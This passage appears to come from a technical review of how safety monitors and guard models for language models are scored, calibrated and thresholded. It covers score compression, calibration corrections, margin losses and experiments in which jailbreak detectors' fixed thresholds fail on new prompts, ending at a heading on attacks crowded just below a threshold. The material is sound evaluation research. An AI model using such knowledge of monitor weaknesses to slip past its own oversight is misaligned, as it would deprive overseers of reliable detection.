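| 0.1 and 0.9 (calibrated) | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0 and 1 (overconfident) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

AUTC and the Brier score both penalise compression, but overconfident scores get the best AUTC, ahead of calibrated ones. Unlike AUTC, the Brier score is proper, which means that no scores can do better on average than the true probabilities.

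Critics of the IDI made this objection years before AUTC existed. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, warned that a poorly calibrated model can look better on the IDI. In their simulations, even the model that generated the data, which no other model could beat, appeared to improve without any new measurements. They found that neither the AUROC nor the Brier score could be inflated this way.

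Van Calster and colleagues show the size of the effect by simulating 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, in which 30.4% of people on average had the disease. They then distorted the true risks, dividing every risk below 30.4% by ten and moving every higher risk nine-tenths of the way to 100%. A person with a 20% risk thus received a score of 2%, and a person with a 40% risk received 94%. The distortion left the AUROC at 0.746 but nearly doubled the discrimination slope, from 0.163 to 0.320, which is equivalent to improving the AUTC from 0.42 to 0.34. The Brier score worsened from 0.177 to 0.270, which is worse than giving everyone the average risk would score. Van Calster and colleagues label both the discrimination slope and the mean absolute error "inadvisable".

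The criticism has a limit, because among calibrated monitors a larger Δ reflects real information about which items are harmful. Cook notes that the IDI is asymptotically equivalent to a difference in rescaled Brier scores. When scores are calibrated, the slope Δ equals 1 − Brier/(π(1 − π)), where π is the share of harmful items. The calibrated monitor in the table has a Δ of 0.64, which matches 1 − 0.09/0.25. In the simulation, the true model's slope of 0.163 almost matches its rescaled Brier score of 0.162, but the distorted model has a slope of 0.320 and a rescaled Brier score of −0.276.

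Calibrating the scores before measuring Δ would stop a developer from inflating Δ, but it would also undo the compression that Δ was supposed to detect. The compressed and overconfident monitors in the table would both become identical to the calibrated one, with the same Δ, so a margin measured after calibration doesn't measure how tightly a monitor's reported scores are clustered.

Overconfidence matters to a monitor's deployer mainly because the scores that earn the best AUTC are saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1. Rounding can make many of these scores identical, so there may be no threshold that matches a strict false-positive target.

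### What the Brier score and calibration error add

The Brier score splits into two parts that separate bad scaling from bad ranking. Let S be an item's score and C the share of items with that score that are harmful. Then

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of C(1 − C).

The left-hand average is the calibration error, the distance between the reported scores and the true shares. The right-hand average is the refinement error, which arises when items with the same score have different outcomes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the split to work by Sanders in 1963 and proves that refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of the scores.

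All three two-score monitors have a refinement error of 0.09. The compressed monitor adds a calibration error of 0.09, the overconfident one adds 0.01 and the calibrated one adds none. Splitting the error this way correctly shows that compression affects the scaling of the scores, not their ranking, but it doesn't show how the monitor would respond to drift. Scores that are all too high, but not compressed, could also produce a calibration error of 0.09.

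Berta and colleagues also found that calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different stages of training. Stopping when the total loss is lowest compromises on both, so they propose training until refinement error is lowest and calibrating afterwards. Calibrating a monitor changes its scores, so any threshold set before calibration has to be updated.

The Brier score can also mislead when harm is rare. If 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every item a score of 0.0001 has a Brier score of about 0.0001, which looks nearly perfect. Rescaling the Brier score against that constant guess fixes this problem, but the result still depends on thresholds the monitor would not use. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that the Brier score is the expected loss of a deployer who sets the threshold according to how heavily they weight false positives relative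 to false negatives, averaged over all possible weightings. A monitor that has to keep its false-positive rate near 0.1% operates in only a small part of that range. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* raises the same concern in medicine and argues against using the score to decide whether a test is worth having.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. A developer sorts the scores into groups, finds the gap in each group between the mean score and the share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Van Calster and colleagues warn that the result depends on the grouping, and Berta and colleagues describe such estimates as biased.

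Grouping scores can make ECE badly misleading when the scores are compressed. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and harmful items, and ten groups that each cover a tenth of the scale, monitor A has an ECE of 0.38 and monitor B has an ECE of 0.02. B scores benign items at about 0.47 and harmful items at about 0.49, when they should score near 0 and near 1. But almost all of B's scores fall in the group from 0.4 to 0.5, where the mean score (0.480) is close to the share of harmful items (0.494), so B looks almost perfectly calibrated. Much narrower groups would raise B's ECE to about 0.47.

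### Separation in standard deviations, and the low end of the ROC curve

Dividing Δ by the standard deviation of the scores within each group gives a margin that linear squeezing can't change. It is 4 for both monitor A and monitor B. This relative margin compares Δ with the ordinary variation between items, not with the drift that a monitor will undergo. It can also miss changes among the highest-scoring benign items.

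Suppose 1% of monitor A's benign items start to score like harmful ones, perhaps because a new group of users asks innocent questions about dangerous chemicals. The separation falls only from 4.0 to 3.8. But at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful items caught drops from 82% to 10%, because the misscored benign items now take up all the allowed false positives.

The TPR at a fixed low FPR detects this, but it describes only one point of the ROC curve. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) judged it too noisy for comparing Anthropic's detectors of prompts about biological weapons, and considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs. The paper instead used a log-space AUROC, which is the area under the curve with the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale, here from 0.001 to 0.1.

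On a log scale from 0.001 to 0.1, false-positive rates between 0.001 and 0.01 take up half the axis. On a linear scale, they would take up about an eleventh of that interval and less than 1% of the full ROC curve's axis. Dividing the area under the curve by the width of the log axis gives the average TPR over the false-positive rates that matter to a deployer. This average depends on more benign items than the TPR at a single false-positive rate does.

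Van Calster and colleagues argue that a minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision theory, because the right threshold follows from the costs of the two errors and how common the disease is. This objection applies to any measure that keeps only part of the ROC curve. It is persuasive for a doctor who can weigh those costs for a patient, but the operator of a monitor often has a fixed budget of refusals or reviews, which sets the limit on false positives. The operator still has to choose the range of false positive rates to measure, and a detector that does better between 0.001 and 0.1 may do worse at 0.0005.

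The table compares the measures on monitor A, its compressed copy B, and A with the 1% of misleading benign items. It assumes equal numbers of benign and harmful items.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B (compressed) | A with 1% misleading benign items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
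| ECE, ten equal-width groups (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Separation in standard deviations | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 82% | 82% | 10% |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

AUTC and the Brier score reflect the compression but not the misleading items, which reduce performance far more at a strict threshold. The low-FPR measures do the reverse. ECE changes most for monitor B, but in the wrong direction.

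### The gap between a frozen threshold and the best one

A developer can also measure fragility directly by setting a threshold on old data and measuring the monitor's error on new data at that same threshold. Subtracting the lowest error that any threshold could achieve on the new data gives the loss that comes from the threshold alone. If that lowest error is higher than the lowest error on the old data, the monitor has lost ranking accuracy, which moving the threshold cannot repair.

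The gap between a monitor's error at its frozen threshold and its best possible error can be measured without choosing score units, which answers the relative-margin objection. When scores shrink, the gap stays the same if drift shrinks with them and grows if it doesn't. For example, suppose error is the average of FPR and FNR, and the reported scores of monitors A and B rise by 0.02 while their thresholds stay fixed. The best possible error is 2.3% for both monitors. A's error at its frozen threshold is also 2.3%, so its gap is almost zero, but B's is 47.7%, a gap of about 45 percentage points.

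The choice of error measure also matters in this example. Monitor A's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2.7%, but its gap is almost zero because it now misses fewer harmful items. A deployer with a strict limit on false alarms would not accept that trade, and should compare false-positive rates or give false alarms more weight.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues open their paper with an example in which changing how the threshold is set reverses which of two models is better. They averaged the loss over all relative costs of the two errors. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, a naive Bayes model had a loss of 0.510 and a decision tree 0.375. When the threshold instead moved so that the share of items placed in one class matched the relative cost, the naive Bayes model's loss fell to 0.188 and the tree's to 0.248. The naive Bayes model ranked items better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67,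 but its scores were poorly suited to a threshold of 0.5. Some of the improvement comes from adapting the threshold to each relative cost rather than from correcting a bad threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX's estimates were too low, so the researchers recalibrated them with an increasing function. The AUROC stayed at 0.911, the Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118 and the ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017. But at the usual 10% threshold, the false-positive rate rose from 36% to 59% after recalibration, while the share of malignant tumours detected rose from 95.4% to 98.4%.

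Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the lowest possible loss is 0.355 per woman both before and after recalibration, because applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change the best achievable result. At the 10% threshold, the loss is about 0.385 before and 0.371 after, so recalibration roughly halved the gap to that minimum. For a monitor with a fixed false-alarm budget, the same update would be a serious failure, even though every standard measure of calibration improved.

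The gap's main drawback is that measuring it requires data from after the drift, and the result applies only to that kind of drift. A developer can simulate drift before release, but has to guess its form. Measuring missed harm also requires labelled harmful items from the new data. False alarms are easier to measure because, when harm is rare, they can be estimated without labels. If 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, harmful items add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of traffic that a monitor flags, so with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the overall alarm rate closely estimates the actual false-positive rate.

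No measure suits every purpose. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and found that some ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another. It concludes that researchers must state which decision a score is meant to support. The table shows what each measure can contribute to that decision for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

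| Measure | Unchanged by linear squeezing? | Unchanged by any strictly increasing rescaling? | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Yes | Yes | Benign and harmful |
| AUTC, or discrimination slope | No | No | Benign and harmful |
| Brier score | No | No | Benign and harmful, in realistic proportions |
| Refinement error | Yes | Yes | Benign and harmful, in realistic proportions |
| Calibration error, including ECE | No | No | Benign and harmful, in realistic proportions |
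| Separation in standard deviations | Yes | No | Benign and harmful |
| TPR at a fixed low FPR | Yes | Yes | Benign to set the threshold, harmful to measure the TPR |
| Log-space AUROC | Yes | Yes | Benign and harmful |
| Frozen-against-best threshold gap | Only if the threshold and the drift change with the scores | Only if the threshold and the drift change with the scores | Benign and harmful from after the drift; for false alarms alone, mostly benign traffic is enough |

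## Experiments on why scores bunch together

A monitor's scores can bunch together unintentionally. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a penalty called the loss, and the choice of loss largely determines where its scores fall. Prompts also matter, because a language model asked for a number tends to reuse a few round ones. Bunching often leaves ranking accuracy intact, so a developer who checks only the AUROC may not notice it.

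### Losses, rare harm and averaging

Log loss, the standard training loss, pushes scores to the ends of the scale. It equals −log q, where q is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. For a harmful item with a raw score of 5, the loss is 0.0067, and raising the raw score to 10 cuts it to 0.00005. Once a flexible model classifies nearly all its training items correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by multiplying every raw score by a larger number. The order of the items stays the same, but the logistic function turns the larger raw scores into probabilities close to 0 or 1.

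Label smoothing pulls scores toward the middle. The developer replaces the training labels 0 and 1 with softer ones, such as 0.05 and 0.95. With these labels, if an item has a probability p of being harmful, the score that minimises the loss is 0.05 + 0.9p, so the range of scores shrinks by only 10%.

Focal loss has a stronger effect in the same direction. Computer-vision researchers devised it in 2017 for finding objects in images, where nearly every candidate region is background. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − q)^γ, so items the model already classifies confidently contribute little to the loss. With γ set to 2, a common choice, the score that minimizes the expected loss for an item with a 90% chance of being harmful is only about 0.69.

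When harmful items are rare in the training data, scores move toward 0. The odds that an item is harmful equal the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Evidence that justifies a score of 0.99 when half the training items are harmful justifies a score of only 0.0098 when 1 in 10,000 is harmful. This change lowers every raw score by 9.2 units, so the distances between raw scores stay the same. The thresholds in Berlin's fraud detector, all below 0.03, fit this pattern.

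The table gives the scores an ideal model would report for four items under each condition. The columns show each item's chance of being harmful when half the training items are harmful.

| Training condition | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, raw scores doubled by overtraining | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.988 | 0.9999 | To the ends |
| Label smoothing (0.05 and 0.95) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.94 | To the middle |
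| Focal loss (γ = 2) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.85 | To the middle |
| Log loss, 1 item in 10,000 harmful | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0098 | To 0 |

The scores rise from left to right in every row, so an ideal model would rank the items identically under all four conditions. Real models may learn different features under different losses, so their rankings can change somewhat.

Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, pushed scores away from 0 and 1 in Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), whereas Berlin's boosted trees saturated. The 2005 result may not hold for current software, which usually trains on log loss and passes the sum through the logistic function. In the same paper, naive Bayes pushed scores toward 0 and 1 because it treats related clues as independent and so counts the same evidence several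 times. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana corrected both distortions by fitting a curve that never decreases, which preserves the ranking except for any ties it creates.

Averaging the scores of several models also pulls them toward the middle, because an average reaches 1 only if every model gives a 1. If four models score an item 1.0 and a fifth scores it 0.5, the average is 0.9. But averaging can improve the monitor too, so a narrow range of scores is not evidence that a monitor is fragile. Suppose five versions of monitor A, whose group means are 0.20 apart, have errors whose variance is half shared and half independent. Averaging them leaves the means 0.20 apart but shrinks the standard deviation within each group from 0.050 to 0.039, so the separation rises from 4.0 to 5.2 standard deviations.

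### Language models asked for a number

A monitor built by prompting a general-purpose model can produce very few distinct scores. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine language models yes-or-no questions from three public datasets and had each model state its confidence. They converted the answers into probabilities of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence became 0.05.

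Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the stated confidences took between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the test cases shared a single level, so moving a threshold past it would change the decision on all of them at once. The ranking was often still good. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used only five levels but had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

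A safety monitor would have somewhat more score levels than these counts suggest. Sun and colleagues count confidence in whichever answer the model chose, so suspicion scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would count as the same level. A monitor that compares a suspicion score with one threshold distinguishes them and could have up to about twice as many levels, but that is still far too few to target a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

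Two other 2026 papers also found that scores bunch together. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 61.1% of the confidence values stated by reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with about 21% if the models had used all whole percentages equally. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 had confidence above 80 out of 100 and only 15 had confidence below 50. Here the bunched scores also rank answers poorly, and a threshold on stated confidence cannot catch errors that score as high as correct answers.

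Asking for more decimal places does not help. When Sun and colleagues asked for three, the extra digits were noise, and ranking accuracy fell in all six combinations they tried, in one case from 0.936 to 0.580.

The model's token probabilities contain more information than the number it writes. If a model gives a 70% probability to writing "2" and 30% to writing "3", a developer can record the average, 2.3. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text with language models, scores this way. Sun and colleagues tested the simplest version, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0, on the two models whose token probabilities they could read. Rounded to four decimals, the scores took 24 to 91 distinct values, and the ranking improved slightly. But most scores were saturated, with a confidence above 0.99 in 65% to 94% of cases.

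Spreading those scores out afterwards helped only because of rounding. Sun and colleagues tried only 200 evenly spaced thresholds and chose the one that let GPT-4o-mini decide the most cases with at most 5% errors. It could decide 0% to 5% of cases with the saturated scores and 63% to 75% with the spread-out scores. A deployer who stored exact scores and could set the threshold anywhere would have gained nothing from spreading them out.

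They also queried each model ten times, with sub-questions about different aspects of the task, and combined the ten answers with a fitted formula. The median number of score levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of ties shrank from 58% of cases to 3%. The ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations, despite ten times as many queries. A plain average of the ten answers ranked cases poorly on one dataset, because high answers counted toward "yes" on some sub-questions and toward "no" on others. The area under the precision-recall curve there averaged 0.462, against 0.912 with fitted weights.

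Training a separate scoring component is another way to get finer scores. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared such a component with models that scored their own answers and with models acting as judges. As the threshold moved, precision and recall changed smoothly for the trained component but in steps for the other two. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained component rejected 82.1% of wrong answers and accepted 76.1% of correct ones.

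None of these four studies used a safety task, but Hu (2026) did in *Safety-Flag*. Hu asked six general-purpose models whether to flag about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Each model stated its confidence from 1 to 10, and Hu also read the token probabilities. For all six models, the token probabilities were better at ranking likely errors, but the stated confidences were better calibrated. Ranking and resolution matter more than calibration for a monitor with a strict threshold, which favours token probabilities where the developer can get them.

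### A stronger auditor and a narrower band

Scores can also bunch together because of the test's difficulty. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool that scores whole models, not single prompts. One language model, the auditor, converses with the target model and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour. Another, the judge, grades each conversation from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for a pass. The tool averages the grades and rescales the result to between 0 and 100, where higher scores are safer. The main experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios, which allow only 33 different scores in a single run.

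The targets were ordinary models and copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Larger auditors lowered the scores of the ordinary models. With GPT-5 as the auditor, those scores fell into a narrow band, which erased the differences between safe models that the tool is meant to measure. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the auditor should match the capability of the models it tests, because an auditor that makes every target fail is useful for finding flaws but not for comparing targets.

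This compression also affected the ranking. The altered models already scored near the bottom of the scale, so the ordinary models' scores moved toward theirs. With a mid-sized judge, replacing a mid-sized auditor with a larger one lowered the AUROC between ordinary and altered models from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest targets, from 0.995 to 0.905 for the next size and from 1.000 to 0.995 for the largest. Each figure is based on ten runs per group, and the 95% interval for the 0.890 figure is 0.71 to 1. With a larger judge, the AUROC did not fall consistently, and for the smallest targets it rose from 0.955 to 1.000.

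How far apart two scores must be to tell them apart depends on how much scores vary between runs. With a large local auditor and judge, a safe model's score in one run was typically 8.3 points from its ten-run average, and averaging nine runs reduced that to 0.9. Two safe models whose scores differ by 3 points therefore can't be distinguished after one run each, but can be after nine. A prompted monitor could have the same problem if a harsher instruction pushed most benign items to the top of its suspicion scale, though the experiment did not test monitors of individual prompts.

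### Saturated scores in guard models

Guard models show the opposite pattern, with scores clustered near 0 and 1. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on twelve public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (accepted at ICLR 2025). They rescaled each guard's probabilities for its two possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to add up to 1. A guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, and the expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far that confidence is from the share of correct choices.

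The average expected calibration error (ECE) for user prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For model responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built on Llama 2. On one test set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidences between 90% and 100%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data but 68.1% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

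A guard can be overconfident and still rank well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard had a high area under the precision-recall curve but made many errors with more than 90% confidence. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the guards compared, at 8.75%. LLaDA-Guard scores a text by how well it fits each class instead of predicting the label directly.

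Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreak prompts. Calibration was generally worse when the guards judged these prompts than when they judged the responses to them. WildGuard had the best F1 score on the prompts, 92.8%, but an ECE of 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are real.)

Liu and colleagues present overconfidence as the general problem, but it cannot explain most of WildGuard's 34.9% ECE here. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the decisions were wrong. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can contribute at most 13.4 percentage points to the ECE, provided both figures come from the same decisions. The remaining 21.5 points or more must come from underconfidence, meaning correct decisions with scores closer to 0.5 than they should have been. If so, the jailbreaks moved many of WildGuard's scores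 toward 0.5 but left most of them on the correct side. F1 doesn't measure this loss of margin, and the ECE is easy to misread because it combines underconfidence with overconfidence.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses by Qwen and 39.4% on responses by Zephyr. A single word could shift some guards' scores. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was blank and 18.2% when the prompt was only the word "unsafe", a drop of 2.6 units on the raw scale.

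### What temperature scaling and contextual calibration change

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct overconfidence. For a guard with two labels, the raw score s is the model's output for "unsafe" minus its output for "safe", and the logistic function turns s into the suspicion score. Temperature scaling replaces s with s/T, where T is a positive number fitted to labelled data. Dividing by a positive number keeps the order of the items, so the AUROC doesn't change. A raw score of 0, which gives a suspicion score of 0.5, stays at 0, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either.

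The apparent margin can widen or narrow. With T = 4, raw scores of 10 and 12 go from 0.99995 and 0.99999 to 0.924 and 0.953, so their gap grows from 0.00004 to about 0.03. Raw scores of −1 and 1 go from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.44 and 0.56, so their gap shrinks from 0.46 to 0.12.

A developer who rescales the scores also has to adjust any threshold other than 0.5. Before rescaling, a threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a raw score of 4.6. If the developer applies a temperature of 4 but leaves the threshold at 0.99, an item needs a raw score of 18.4 to raise an alarm, and the monitor may catch almost nothing.

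Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias toward one label and needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard a blank input and records the probability it assigns to each label. For every real input, the developer divides each label's probability by the one recorded for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this adds the same constant to every raw score, which keeps the ranking the same but can change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5.

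Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature for each guard on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, and applied it to all the datasets. The table gives the average ECE as a percentage before correction, after temperature scaling (TS) and after contextual calibration (CC).

| Guard | Prompts: before | Prompts: TS | Prompts: CC | Responses: before | Responses: TS | Responses: CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
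| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| HarmBench Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
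| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

Most of the gains are small. Temperature scaling never lowered an average error by more than 3.3 percentage points, and it made MD-Judge worse. Contextual calibration worked best on prompts for four of the six guards but nearly tripled MD-Judge's error on responses.

WildGuard's results show how contextual calibration can fail. Given a blank prompt, WildGuard puts the probability of "safe" at 99.5%. After calibration, it treats any prompt with a lower probability of "safe" as unsafe. Its expected calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, which also includes harmless text. A guard that flagged nearly everything would produce this pattern.

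Hu got much better results from temperature scaling. The six general-purpose models had ECEs between 0.126 and 0.368, and fitting one temperature per model reduced these by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how saturated the original scores were. At a temperature of 9, a raw score of 9 gives 0.73 instead of 0.9999.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset and applied them to others. Hu also corrected general-purpose models rather than guards, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that a fitted temperature, like a threshold, may not suit new data.

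Hu also compared the general-purpose models with four guards on the same items. The guards had lower false-positive rates than the general-purpose average of 32.9%. On benchmarks without known overlap with their training data, their average ECE was 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A different operating point can produce both fewer false alarms and more misses. Good calibration also did not guarantee a useful monitor. OLMo 2, a general-purpose model, had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items.

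Both corrections help someone who needs to read the scores as probabilities or must use a fixed threshold such as 0.5, but neither increases the relative margin.

### Training for a margin

A developer could instead try to build the margin in during training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this for image retrieval in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (2023). An image retrieval system matches two images if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A threshold that works for coats may produce many false matches for T-shirts. A safety monitor would have a similar problem if harmless chemistry questions scored higher than harmless cooking questions.

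The Operating-Point-Inconsistency Score (OPIS) measures how much performance at a shared threshold differs between classes of images. For each class i and threshold d, the utility U_i(d) is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and 1 minus the false-positive rate. OPIS is the squared difference between U_i(d) and the average utility, averaged over all classes and over a chosen range of thresholds. A lower score is better. In the paper's experiments, the range covered false-positive rates from 1% to 10%, which is looser than most safety monitors need. Rescaling all the distances linearly would also rescale the range of thresholds and leave OPIS unchanged, so a developer can't improve the score that way.

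Accuracy and threshold consistency improved together among weak models, but among the strongest models, methods that raised accuracy tended to make thresholds less consistent.

The threshold-consistent margin loss adds to an ordinary training loss a penalty for matching pairs whose similarity is below one limit and non-matching pairs whose similarity is above another. The recommended limits are about 0.9 for matching pairs and 0.5 for non-matching pairs. With these limits, a matching pair with a similarity of 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.2, and a non-matching pair with a similarity of 0.6 incurs 0.1. The loss averages the penalties over only the pairs that incur one, so training concentrates on pairs near the threshold.

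On iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, adding this loss to a strong existing method cut OPIS from 0.00037 to 0.00017 and raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 83.9% to 84.8%. Across four datasets, the loss reduced OPIS by 3.7% to 77.3%, and accuracy usually held steady or improved slightly. But when the limit for non-matching pairs was too strict, at 0.25, accuracy fell below that of the model trained without the extra loss. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when test data differ greatly from training data, which is when a deployer would most want a margin.

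*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses a margin loss to train detectors of unfamiliar images. It gives each image an energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^f over the classifier's raw class scores f. The energy is low when at least one class fits the image well. The loss penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and unfamiliar training images whose energy is below a second, higher limit. Because energy has no fixed scale, a network can widen the gap between the two groups' energies partly by enlarging all its raw scores, which would not make it more robust to drift. Training on unfamiliar images can also improve the ranking, so better detection after such training does not prove that the margin helped.

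Neither paper tests its loss on a safety monitor. The closest experiment on a guard model trains for calibration instead of separation. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including single prompts, conversations and records of AI agents using tools. For each version of a case, their loss compares the guard's confidence with the average probability the guard gives to the correct label on the other versions. The loss penalises confidence above that average more heavily than confidence below it and ignores gaps within a set tolerance.

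On three benchmarks with formats or policies absent from the guard's training data, the average ECE was 7.9% with this loss and 30.0% without it. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 18.5%. The guard's F1 scores barely changed, so nearly all the improvement was in the scale of the scores.

Pham and colleagues also used a confidence threshold chosen on development data to decide which cases the guard could handle without review. The guard trained with the calibration loss handled 73% to 78% of cases in the new benchmarks, against 34% to 42% for the guard trained without it. The guard trained without the loss had a higher F1 score on the smaller set of cases it kept, so part of the difference is a trade-off between handling more cases and classifying them well. The experiment supports training a guard on several formats if its threshold has to work on all of them, but it does not test whether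 a wider score margin makes the threshold more reliable.

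## Experiments that change what the monitor reads

In a frozen-threshold experiment, researchers set a monitor's threshold on one set of prompts, then measure its error rates on another set without adjusting anything. The underlying language model usually stays the same, so any drift in the error rates comes from the prompts. These experiments show that real monitors' error rates drift a good deal when the prompts change. They provide less evidence about margin, because a monitor can fail on new prompts for several reasons, which researchers often don't separate.

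### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors with four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak prompts. Four of the detectors read the chat model's internals. MTK compares internal states with those for stored benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, the adjustments that training would make to the model in response to a prompt. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden layers for signs of refusal, and the fourth is an ordinary linear activation probe. The fifth detector, a baseline, uses only the text and measures its perplexity, or how improbable the wording is according to a language model.

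They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts written by real chatbot users, from ToxicChat. The table gives the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
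| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity baseline | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target, as did 19 of 20 on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so a rate of up to about 9% could arise by chance, but most of the rates are higher. The small sample doesn't explain MTK's result either, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false positives.

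For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because the benign examples used to build the detector also included Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly.

These rates roughly indicate how large the drift is relative to the spread of the scores. If MTK's benign scores were normally distributed and kept the same spread, a rise from 5% to 11.6% would require an upward shift of 0.45 standard deviations, and a rise to 27.2% would require 1.04. On Llama-2 the shift would be 0.93 standard deviations, while MTK's average AUROC there, 0.935, corresponds to a separation between the two classes of only about 2.1 standard deviations. Drift that large would ruin a strict threshold even if the monitor's scores did not occupy a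 narrow band.

The low threshold also made MTK look better at catching attacks. Averaged over the twelve families, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 at the Dolly threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues instead set the threshold so that about 5% of real users' prompts raised an alarm, MTK caught 57.0%.

### Attacks crowded just below the threshold

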